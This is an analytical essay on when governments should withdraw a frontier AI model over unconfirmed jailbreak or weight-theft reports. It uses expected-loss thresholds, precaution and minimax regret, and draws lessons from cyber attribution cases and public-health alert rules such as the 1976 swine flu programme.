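The policy with the lowest losses is to withdraw the model when the probability of compromise is 10% or more, as the 7% threshold implies. But 72 of the 100 withdrawals under this policy are false alarms, so one false alarm is poor evidence that a government decided badly.

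The example also shows a weakness in the formula. If a government took frontier models offline 100 times, the hundredth withdrawal would do more harm than the first. Customers would leave, and officials would have to raise *K* and *F* as false alarms accumulated, which would raise the threshold.

Choosing the wrong cut-off can be expensive even if the evidence is good. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) examined an inspection method that uses a voltage reading to decide whether to repair a structure. The best cut-off gave an expected cost of €1.4 million. With the same instrument, a cut-off that earlier researchers had recommended gave €1.9 million, 34% more by the review's calculation.

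All of this depends on officials' probability estimates being accurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to false positives. Suppose that only 2 of the 50 reports rated at 10% were true. Withdrawing over all 50 would then lead to a loss of 1,680 units, compared with 1,000 for ignoring them. A government that uses a low threshold therefore needs to know how accurate its officials' past estimates have been, and should probably lower the estimates of officials with no track record.

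People may also exploit a low threshold once they know about it. A competitor or a hostile state could get a model withdrawn by planting a report that is just convincing enough. As planted reports became more common, officials would have less reason to believe any one report, and one that would once have justified a withdrawal might no longer do so. But this would protect officials only if they noticed that reports had become less reliable.

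### Precaution on both sides

Some people would object to weighing the costs at all. Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, whoever creates a risk must prove that it is acceptable, and a regulator may step in without showing that harm is likely. By that standard, Fable 5 would stay offline until Anthropic proved that the reported jailbreak was harmless.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. The June order fits his argument, because precaution could have supported either choice. Leaving the models online might have helped attackers, while withdrawing them hampered defenders.

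Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version, but not the more modest idea that a small chance of disaster can justify an expensive response. He accepts that idea, and gives spending against terrorism as an example. The formula reflects it too, because a larger *H* lowers the threshold. Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, agree with part of his critique but find his proposals deficient, partly because the proposals don't solve known problems with cost-benefit analysis.

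The case for precaution is stronger when one option is more exposed than the other to unforeseen harms. Dominitz and Manski account for such harms by adding a "residual state", which covers whatever the list of known possibilities leaves out. Suppose a jailbreak report has a 6% chance of being true and, based on the known harms, leaving the model online is better than withdrawing it by 5.4 units. If an official gives unforeseen outcomes a weight of one-tenth, precaution justifies withdrawal only if leaving the model online would do at least 54 units more unforeseen harm than withdrawing it.

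Keeping a frontier model in use and withdrawing it may both bring unpleasant surprises, so a defender of precaution needs more than the possibility of surprise to justify withdrawal. The argument for precaution looks stronger for a three-day-old model with new abilities than for one that hospitals have used for a year, because possibly nobody knows everything that would stop working without the older model.

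James Lewis takes the opposite extreme in an article for the think tank CEPA criticising the June order. He wants export controls to rest on experience and evidence, and argues that the government overstated the danger and should have released some of whatever intelligence it had. His complaint about disclosure is reasonable. But if he means that a government should never act before harm has been demonstrated, it would have to ignore a 17% chance of losing 500 units even when it could prevent most of the loss for 20 or 30. Lewis could answer that 500 is too high an estimate of *H*, and published test results could help to settle that disagreement.

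### When nobody knows the probability

The formula needs a value for *p*, and officials may not have one they trust. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for rules that would protect an AI system once the probability that it is sentient passes some threshold. Nobody can apply such a rule with confidence if they are unsure which side of the threshold a system falls on.

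For a single decision that can't wait, only the average value of *p* matters, because the expected costs in the formula rise in a straight line with *p*. An official who thinks the chance of a theft is equally likely to be 4% or 30% should act as if it were 17%. Low confidence is a better reason to check than to do nothing, because new evidence can change an uncertain estimate a lot.

Officials who feel unable to average the possibilities could use minimax regret, which needs only a range. Regret is how much worse the outcome of a choice is than the outcome of the best choice would have been. The official finds the largest regret each option could lead to and picks the option for which it is smallest. Dominitz and Manski show that this means acting if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

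Suppose the chance that a live jailbreak report is true lies between 1% and 20%. Withdrawing the model causes the most regret if the chance is 1%, when the loss is 25.9 units greater than from doing nothing. Doing nothing causes the most regret if the chance is 20%, when the loss is 52 units greater than from withdrawing. The official should withdraw because the largest possible regret is smaller. The midpoint of the range, 10.5%, is also above the 7% threshold.

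The result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the top were 13%, the midpoint would fall to 7%, slightly below the exact threshold of 7.3%, and the official should leave the model online. Someone who wants a model withdrawn therefore only has to persuade officials that a higher figure is conceivable. An official who knows nothing, and so uses a range of 0% to 100%, gets a midpoint of 50% and would withdraw a model over any rumour of a live jailbreak.

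Dominitz and Manski's new proposal reduces this problem. The official gives each possible value of *p* a weight between 0 and 1, based on how seriously they take it, and multiplies the regret by that weight. If the only possible values are 1% and 20%, and the official gives 20% half weight, the weighted regrets to compare are 25.9 and 26, and the choice becomes a toss-up. The weights are still a matter of judgment, but other people can see and challenge them.

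*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that minimax regret is easy to confuse with maximin. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, which makes it a poor guide for responding to reports of stolen weights. If the theft is real, the total loss is 495 units if the model is withdrawn and 500 if nothing is done, so maximin favours withdrawal even on a wild rumour. It ignores the 30 units that withdrawal loses if the rumour is false. Minimax regret counts them, and with no information about *p* it would leave the model online.

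### Catastrophes that swamp the sum

A very small chance of an enormous loss can largely determine the result of the calculation. Suppose that if a jailbreak report is true, there is a 1% chance that the damage will be 1,000,000 units instead of 500. The expected harm rises to 10,495 units, and the threshold for withdrawal falls from 7% to less than 0.4%. Almost any report would then justify withdrawal, even though nearly all of the expected harm comes from a guess about an event that has never happened.

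Leaving such possibilities out would be a mistake. Farber warns that agencies are bad at imagining unlikely disasters, such as terrorists using airliners as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. He also points out that when a harm has a small chance of being enormous, it is wrong to ask only whether it will probably exceed the break-even level.

But catastrophes can appear on both sides of the calculation. Suppose withdrawing the model has a one in a thousand chance of leaving defenders without it when they need it to stop an equally large attack. That adds 1,000 units to *K* and raises the threshold to about 12%, higher than it was with no catastrophes in the calculation. An official could justify either decision by counting the extreme cases on only one side.

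The official should also ask how much of the catastrophe the withdrawal would prevent. Anyone who cites an extreme harm should be able to explain how this model makes it possible and how this measure would stop it. If they can't, it is better to show what the decision would be with and without the extreme case than to include a guess in a single estimate.

One alternative Farber describes is to take a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. With *p* between 1% and 20%, and the original harm of 500 units, withdrawal scores better if the worst case gets more than about a third of the weight. The method doesn't determine the right weight, but it replaces a vague appeal to caution with a number that a minister can defend or change.

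Catastrophic possibilities also matter least for the decisions governments face most often. The cheap step is worth taking at a probability of 0.4% even when the calculation leaves out catastrophes, so officials can take it without settling the argument about catastrophic risk.

### Who gets the blame

A mistake may harm officials differently from how it harms the public. Suppose an official expects a missed theft to damage their career fifty times as much as a false alarm would. Their personal threshold for acting is then 1 in 51, or about 2%, while the public's in the main example is 7%. They will want to withdraw models over reports rated at 3% or 5%, which is too cautious for the public.

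Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, write that intelligence agencies get blamed for both false positives and false negatives, and call the result "accountability ping-pong". American agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just been blamed for one kind of mistake has a reason to risk the other.

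With frontier models, false alarms may even attract more blame than missed thefts. When a government withdraws a model, customers notice within hours, and in June security experts were protesting by the second day. If the government ignores a true report of theft, the thief may use the copy quietly for years. An official who feared both mistakes equally would act only on reports at least 50% likely to be true, and so would leave a model online even when a 17% chance of theft justified withdrawing it. Farber adds that people tend to risk a large loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one, and that they give too little weight to losses even a short time away. Both habits would make officials too slow to act.

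One remedy is to judge the probability separately from the possible harms, as Tetlock and Mellers recommend. Analysts would estimate *p*, and ministers would decide how much an outage or an attack matters. If the decision went wrong, investigators could see whether the analysts had misjudged the evidence or the ministers had misjudged the harms. In June, neither the government nor any agency published a probability or an estimate of the harm, so outsiders can't tell whether officials saw a small chance of great harm or a large chance of modest harm.

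Numerical thresholds for action aren't standard practice anywhere in AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks risks by urgency and possible consequences but sets no numerical thresholds for either. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) wants governments to agree on responses and some triggers before an incident. An official who follows a plan agreed in advance is easier to defend if the report proves false. But Mehta also warns that people will find ways around any fixed threshold, so it may be wiser to publish the method and keep the exact figures private.

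A government can also hold analysts accountable for the accuracy of their probabilities. Psychologists have often found that judging people by results makes their decisions worse, because they become defensive. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this on more than a thousand forecasters over ten months and found that accountability for outcomes had long-run benefits. But the forecasters answered many questions, while a government may see only a few serious reports a year. It could get a larger sample by scoring smaller predictions along the way, such as whether testers will reproduce a jailbreak by Friday.

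## What do cyber attribution cases teach?

American officials have been acting on unconfirmed reports of computer break-ins since at least 1998, long enough to see how some of those reports turned out. Most of the hard cases involved attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Investigators combine technical traces with other intelligence, and political leaders then judge whether the result is good enough to act on. Confidence in an attribution usually builds over weeks, and sometimes over years, but the people defending a network rarely have that long.

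### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in, what code they used and which servers they worked from. Other analysts combine those findings with outside intelligence to assess how much preparation the attack took and whether a known group has done anything similar. Senior officials then consider who was responsible, why, and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from each level to the next. For example, a server's records may show exactly how someone broke in without showing what a foreign government hoped to gain.

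Many technical traces are weaker evidence than they seem. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and paused at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan point out that such patterns are easy to fake, as are the language settings on the computer used to write the code, though investigators still rely on both. The most convincing evidence tends to come from hackers' mistakes, such as forgetting to turn on the software that hides their IP address.

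Intelligence from outside a hacked network can make up for weak traces inside it. In 1998, American investigators discovered a long series of intrusions, which they called Moonlight Maze, into the Pentagon, NASA and other organizations. The FBI was overwhelmed at first, but in early 1999 a Defense Department team joined in. It added intercepted communications, human informants and old aerial or satellite images, which it searched for new communications equipment on suspects' buildings. Those sources, more than the traces on the hacked machines, allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

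Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution gets worse the less time investigators have, and that political events may move faster than the investigation. But more time helps only if it brings new evidence.

Politics also affects attribution. Governments decide for themselves when an attribution is good enough to act on, and they put more effort into it when the damage is greater. This discretion is reasonable, but it also lets officials settle for weak evidence against a country they already distrust. Rid and Buchanan give the hypothetical example of Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

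They also distrust attempts to reduce attribution to a calculation, because a formula can hide a lack of insight. That warning is fair for the action thresholds in the previous section, which help an official act on a probability but not estimate one. Rid and Buchanan still want governments and security companies to state how likely their conclusions are and to admit what they don't know.

Governments decide separately whether to make an attribution public. Rid and Buchanan favour publishing details because doing so makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts improve on it and helps other organisations defend themselves. Egloff and Smeets (2021) are more cautious in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, arguing that more public attribution isn't always better and that a government should first consider what it wants an accusation to achieve, how allies will react and what the law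 allows.

A government can get some of the benefits of openness without accusing anyone. When the Russian security company Kaspersky published reports on two spying operations in 2013, it named no suspect or country. The operators withdrew anyway, according to Rid and Buchanan.

### Solar Sunrise and the Illinois water pump

In February 1998, someone began breaking into unclassified Pentagon computers while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise, and the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published records of it. By 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems. The intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

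The timing and the route made Iraq a plausible suspect. Early on, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre recalled that after about a week, officials were convinced the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but the foreign connection left them unsure. After about three weeks, investigators identified two 16-year-olds in California and an older Israeli teenager who was guiding them.

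So the intrusion was real, but the suspicion of Iraq was wrong. Emirnet was weak evidence because anyone can route an attack through another country, and so was the timing, because teenagers break into military computers in peacetime too. Officials still had good reason to worry. The National Security Archive quotes CIA director George Tenet as saying that the intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the Pentagon needed to send forces abroad.

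Much of the response would have made sense whoever the attackers were. They were using a known flaw in the Solaris 2.4 operating system, and the US Pacific Command told its staff to install security patches, check when files had changed and stop assuming that traffic from other government addresses was safe. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reported that the Pentagon was also installing firewalls around its unclassified systems. This work was still useful when the culprits turned out to be teenagers, whereas attacking Iraq in retaliation would have been a disaster.

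The Illinois case of 2011 was a false alarm. A pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, and a repairman looking through the computer logs noticed that someone had connected from Russia five months earlier, using a contractor's name and password. On 10 November a state intelligence centre reported, under the heading "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", that a hacker in Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. A security blogger passed the report to journalists, and some news outlets described the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

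The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, was on holiday in Russia with his family that June when the water district called and asked him to look at some data, so he logged in. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a single phone call to him would have cleared the matter up. It would have explained the login, and officials could have checked his story against his travel records, but it would not have explained what had happened to the pump, which investigators were still examining after they had ruled out an intrusion.

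Federal officials were more careful than the state centre. While the story was spreading, a Department of Homeland Security spokesman said there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure or public safety, according to KrebsOnSecurity. ICS-CERT, the department's team for industrial control systems, learned of the state's report on 16 November. It examined a log file that did not support the claim, then sent investigators to the site with the FBI's agreement. On 23 November, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) reported that the investigators had found no evidence of an intrusion, a stolen password or malicious traffic from Russia. This was 13 days after the state's report, but only a week after ICS-CERT learned of it.

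The blogger, Joe Weiss, complained that the authorities had failed to warn other water companies. He had a point, even though the report was false. The authorities could have asked utilities to check for unexpected remote logins without mentioning Russia, and the check would have taken each utility an hour or two. The state centre's mistake was to present a guess as a finding. The log was accurate, but it recorded only an address and a password, from which the centre inferred a theft, a foreign attacker and sabotage.

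### The forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began to disable the games' computers. *Olympic Destroyer* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how the organisers' technical staff spent the evening rebuilding servers that the malware kept wrecking. Shortly before midnight, they disconnected the whole network from the internet, including the public website. By 5 am, a security contractor had produced an antivirus update that recognised the malware. The staff reset passwords at 6:30 and started restoring all services just before 8 am, about 12 hours after the attack began. The day's events went ahead with little more than some Wi-Fi trouble.

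At that point, nobody knew who was responsible. Security companies soon found leads pointing to several groups. The code resembled software from Chinese hackers and from the North Korean group Lazarus, and SecurityWeek also reported signs of a group that many experts link to the Russian state. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) left the question open and suggested that someone might have planted some of the leads to confuse researchers.

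The most convincing clue was forged. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record called the Rich header to most Windows programs, listing the tools used to build them. On 13 February Kaspersky found that the file-wiping part of the Olympic software had exactly the same header as a known Lazarus program. This would normally be strong evidence that the same people built both, but Kaspersky's analysts thought the match was too good to be true and kept it to themselves while they checked.

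Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it started up in a way that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone must have copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a second copy of the software, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun, in which the attackers seem to have forgotten to forge the header.

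A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the possibility of forgery matters. Suppose investigators had put the chance that Lazarus was responsible at 30% before they found the match. If half of Lazarus's programs would have such a header, and only one in a thousand of anyone else's would, the match raises the probability to 99.5%. But if one in ten of the other possible attackers would plant it, the match raises the probability to only about 68%. Officials who receive a perfect match should therefore ask who else had both the skill and a reason to forge it.

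About two weeks after the attack, anonymous US intelligence officials said that Russian military spies had carried it out and tried to make it look like North Korea's work, according to South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*. Governments took much longer to say so officially. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of a unit of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and accused two of them of writing parts of the malware used in the attack. No court has tested those charges. Britain blamed the same unit on 19 October, and the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more.

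The staff in Pyeongchang isolated their network in about four hours, but the formal accusations came 32 months after the attack. If the organisers had waited to learn who was attacking them, the games would have ended before they acted. South Korea would have punished the wrong country if it had retaliated against North Korea because of the header, as the attackers seem to have intended.

### The Supermicro story

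On 4 October 2018, the magazine Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*. It said that Chinese agents had hidden spying chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had ended up in servers at almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 people, nearly all of them anonymous, for various parts of the story.

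Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips and was not under a gag order. Within two days, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro's shares had already lost about 40% of their value in a day. That December, Supermicro said an outside investigations firm had tested samples of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg did not retract the story. In February 2021 it published a longer one, *The Long Hack*, which Supermicro also rejected.

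Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. This counts heavily against the story, because it implied that there were many, and any laboratory with a board and an X-ray machine could look for one. The 17 sources are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they spoke about different parts of the story and some may have heard it from the same place. One of the few named experts, Joe FitzPatrick, later told the podcast Risky Business that the published account was uncomfortably close to the theoretical attack he had described to the reporter.

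The story could still be partly true. An intelligence agency that had found such a chip would have reasons to keep it secret, and companies and governments might not want to admit a breach. But that argument would make almost any claim about spying impossible to disprove, so officials shouldn't give it much weight without supporting evidence.

No government publicly ordered customers to remove Supermicro's servers. That looks like the right decision, because anyone worried about the boards could inspect a few machines at little cost before replacing thousands. Supermicro still lost a great deal. A false report can do much of the damage of an official false alarm before any official acts, and a quick public statement from people who have checked may be the most useful thing a government can offer.

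### Two quick responses: SolarWinds and PHP

Officials moved much faster in December 2020, on much better evidence. On Sunday 13 December, the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. FireEye had found the back door while investigating a breach of its own network. It published technical details that others could use to look for it, and SolarWinds confirmed which versions of Orion were affected.

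CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 that night, ordering US federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report back by noon on Monday. Agencies with the expertise first had to copy the memory of the affected machines to preserve evidence for investigators. The directive did not name the attackers. On 5 January 2021, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and ODNI called the operation "likely Russian in origin", and in April the White House formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

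About 18,000 customers had installed a tainted update, but the attackers went further into only a small fraction of those networks. In February 2021 the White House official Anne Neuberger counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Many organisations that switched Orion off therefore had no intruder to remove. The directive still wasn't a false alarm, because the back door was real and nobody could tell that Sunday which networks the attackers had used.

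But the directive also left agencies without a tool for monitoring their networks just when they needed to search them for intruders, much as some NSA teams lost Mythos 5 in June 2026. It also came late, because the attackers had been sending out tainted updates since the spring, and switching off Orion did not remove attackers who had already moved to other machines.

In October 2026 website owners had to act with less certainty. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write an exploit before owners could protect their sites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21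 October, including some for versions they no longer supported.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, has since described confirmed attacks on real targets, including Palo Alto Networks devices, but its summary gives no count of victims. OffSeq also says attempts began shortly before the patches came out.

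The quiet week could mean either that the BBC and Wikimedia overreacted or that their response worked. Finding out would require comparing attacks on sites that limited access with attacks on similar sites that stayed open. The organisations didn't need to know who might attack to make the decision, and it was at least easy to defend at the time because the flaws were real, the restrictions were temporary, and each organisation was limiting access to its own site.

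### Closing a hole and accusing a state

Defenders in these cases usually acted long before anyone had a reliable answer about the attacker.

| Case | Protective step | Answer about who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Patches and log checks while the search went on | Teenagers, after about three weeks |
| Illinois water pump | None needed | Nobody, 13 days after the state's report |
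| Olympic Destroyer | Network cut off in about 4 hours | Russia, unofficially after two weeks and officially after 32 months |
| Supermicro | No public order | No confirmed attack |
| SolarWinds | Orion switched off within about a day | "Likely" Russia after 23 days, formal accusation after four months |
| PHP flaws | Access limited and patches released within days | Not needed |

Officials need less certainty to patch a vulnerability than to accuse a state. A patch works against every attacker, so they only need to know that the vulnerability exists. To accuse a state, they also need to know that someone exploited it and that the state was responsible. If there is a 90% chance that an intrusion took place, and a 50% chance that a particular government ordered it given that it took place, the accusation has only a 45% chance of being right.

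A mistaken accusation also does far more harm than a needless patch. Suppose that sanctions cost 5 units in any case, do another 200 units of damage if the accused government is innocent, and would prevent 30% of a 500-unit harm if it is guilty. By the formula in the previous section, the threshold for imposing them is

$$\frac{5 + 200}{0.3 \times 500 + 200} \approx 59\%$$

The government should hold off on sanctions if it has a 45% chance of being right. It should take the low-effort step in the same section immediately, because the threshold for that step was 0.4%. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds are so far apart that a wide gap would remain even if the numbers changed a lot.

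A government has to identify an attacker before it can respond by legal, diplomatic or military means, as Rid and Buchanan write, so it has to keep investigating after it has fixed the vulnerability. They say the same of almost any response, but the staff in Pyeongchang responded effectively to an attacker they could not name.

Knowing the attacker can also help with defence. If Iraq had been behind Solar Sunrise, patching Solaris would have been far from sufficient, because the Pentagon would also have had to plan for sabotage of its supply lines in the Gulf. Officials can prepare in private for a possibility like that, but they need much better evidence before they announce their suspicion.

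Six well-known cases can't show how often early suspicions are wrong. People remember Solar Sunrise and the water pump because the mistakes were embarrassing, and a correct guess about a routine intrusion doesn't become famous. The cases are better evidence about which responses still work when the first theory is wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The lesson applies most easily to small measures. If a developer hears that an intruder is using a customer's account, it can suspend the account without knowing who the intruder is. When China-linked access to Mythos was suspected in June 2026, doubt about one customer was enough to justify cutting that customer off while someone checked, but a public claim that China had used the model would have needed far more evidence.

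Withdrawing a whole model takes it away from all its users, which a patch rarely does. A patch may mean restarting a server, but service then resumes. The closest parallels to the June shutdown are the Olympic staff's decision to disconnect their network and the order to switch off Orion, and both were more limited. The Olympic outage lasted about 12 hours, mostly overnight. The Orion directive bound only federal civilian agencies, which could use other tools to monitor their networks. These cases are therefore weak support for withdrawing a frontier model worldwide for nearly 19 days.

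Software flaws are also easier to fix permanently than weaknesses in an AI model. A patch can remove the faulty code, and testers can confirm that the old attack no longer works, but a new safety filter may stop one jailbreak and miss the next. However, the developer of a hosted model can update it for every user at once, while website owners have to install a PHP patch themselves. OffSeq says that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the fixes came out.

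The larger difficulty is that outside investigators may have no evidence to examine. Olympic Destroyer left copies of itself on the machines it attacked, so rival companies could analyze it and check each other's theories, and one of them found the forged header. An intruder who uses a hosted model may leave no evidence outside the developer's own logs, and a thief who uses stolen weights may leave none at all.

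With so few traces, investigators may be tempted to rely on a foreign internet address, the sort of clue that misled people in Illinois. An address shows, at best, where a connection came from. Mimlitz was an American contractor doing his job while in Russia, and a Russian spy could as easily connect through a rented server in Ohio.

Attribution may therefore take longer and fail more often for AI models than for ordinary hacking. That strengthens the case for measures that work whoever the attacker is. It also means a government can't count on a security company to expose a forged clue the way Kaspersky did, unless the developer lets outsiders examine the available evidence.

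## What do biosecurity alerts teach?

Public health officials often depend on evidence that somebody else holds, sometimes a government with reasons to keep quiet. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about some outbreaks before it knows how serious they are, and WHO can ask about outbreaks that a government hasn't reported. The regulations are the closest existing model for handling uncorroborated reports about AI. Some biosecurity alarms also have records long enough to count how often they were wrong.

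### Reporting before anyone is sure

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of Annex 2 of the regulations, which has a flow chart for officials who learn of an outbreak. They must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus and any new subtype of human flu. For other events, they ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might well spread abroad, and whether it might well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise officials reassess when they know more.

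This low threshold makes sense because reporting an outbreak that dies out does little harm. The harm is small partly because WHO generally doesn't pass the information to other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or seen signs that control measures will fail.

Articles 9 and 10 deal with reports from anyone else, such as a doctor, a newspaper or another government. WHO may consider such a report but must ask the country concerned to verify it before acting on it. The country has 24 hours to reply and share whatever information it has. WHO must also offer to help investigate. WHO can keep the source's identity confidential only with good reason, so the country usually learns who made the claim and can respond to it. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that the government had not given it the details of the threat, and a similar rule for AI would have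 required officials to provide them.

WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected them. Two changes from "may" to "should" matter most for unconfirmed reports. A country that doesn't know enough to answer the four questions should now keep WHO informed anyway. If a country refuses WHO's help, WHO should now tell other countries what it knows, provided the risk is large enough. The amendments also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Members turned down a proposal for a lower level, which would have let WHO recommend action before a full emergency. That is a pity, because a graduated response is most useful when there is still little evidence.

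The four questions adapt fairly easily to AI models:

| Question in Annex 2 | Equivalent for a model | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Could the compromise cause serious harm? | Disputed |
| Is the event unusual? | Does it differ from the jailbreaks that testers find all the time? | Probably not |
| Might it spread abroad? | Could other people copy the technique or the weights? | Yes, if the technique got out |
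| Might it lead to restrictions? | Might a government or customers stop using the model? | Yes |

Amazon's report would have qualified with two yeses, even though the two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. A rule like this can therefore require a developer to report a problem without first settling that dispute, which delayed everything else in June. The rule would not determine whether the government should withdraw the model, a decision that needs a much higher threshold.

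The weakness of the regulations is that WHO can't punish a government that misses the 24-hour deadline or gives a false answer. A national government has more power over a developer than WHO has over a country, so a similar deadline might work better for AI than it has for disease.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Many had an ordinary strain of flu called A/Victoria, but some had a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 confirmed cases, one fatal, and estimates from blood tests that the virus infected about 230 recruits.

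The June 2026 compromise was real but its importance was disputed, and the same was true of this outbreak. The virus had spread from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. However, doctors who searched the surrounding area from 10 February found only A/Victoria. Outside the base, laboratories had confirmed that strain in 301 people by 19 March and had not isolated the pig virus from anyone. Dowdle (2006) writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that in March there was no evidence either way about whether a pandemic would come. Finding no pig virus outside the base was surely some evidence against a pandemic, but it was weak evidence because the 1918 pandemic had taken months to build up after an early outbreak at another army base.

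David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time, co-wrote a first-hand account of what happened next, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). On 13 March he recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population. He argued in his memo that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million. The programme started late, after children failed to respond to a single dose in trials and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their legal liability. It then vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks.

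No epidemic came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among people who had received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the risk for vaccinated adults at 9.5 times that of other adults. The disorder is so rare that this amounted to about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* reports that a scientific review reached the same rate in 2003. Among 45 million people, that would be about 450 extra cases.

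No ordinary trial would have found this risk. In a trial of 5,000 people, the expected number of extra cases is 0.05. Withdrawing an AI model that millions of people use poses the same problem, because some of the harm will become visible only after everyone has lost access.

Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, arguing that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They have an obvious interest in saying so, since Sencer lost his job over the programme. But their argument does justify the spending, because $137 million was little to pay for protection against another pandemic like the one in 1918. It is harder to defend vaccinating 45 million people after months in which nobody had found the virus spreading. Sencer and Millar concede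 that the decision to begin immunisation is open to "serious question and debate".

### Stopping rules

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) investigated the programme at the request of Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary. Its most useful passage for AI, in the chapter *Reflections*, recounts that someone named Alexander had asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. Nobody answered. Officials had told Ford only that a pandemic was a strong possibility and that its probability was unknown. As long as his advisers kept repeating this, Ford had no reason to reconsider, however many months passed without a case.

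An explicit estimate of the chance of a pandemic would have helped officials decide whether to begin injections. Suppose that in March they had put that chance at 10%, and had expected that if a pandemic was coming, doctors would have an 80% chance of finding the virus spreading by September. With no cases by September, Bayes' rule would have lowered the chance of a pandemic to about 2%. If officials had also agreed in March to begin injections only if the chance was above 5%, they would have kept the vaccine in storage. These figures are invented, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that the doctors and scientists involved disliked giving such estimates. Officials can set a stopping rule without estimates if they agree to start injections only after something they can observe, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

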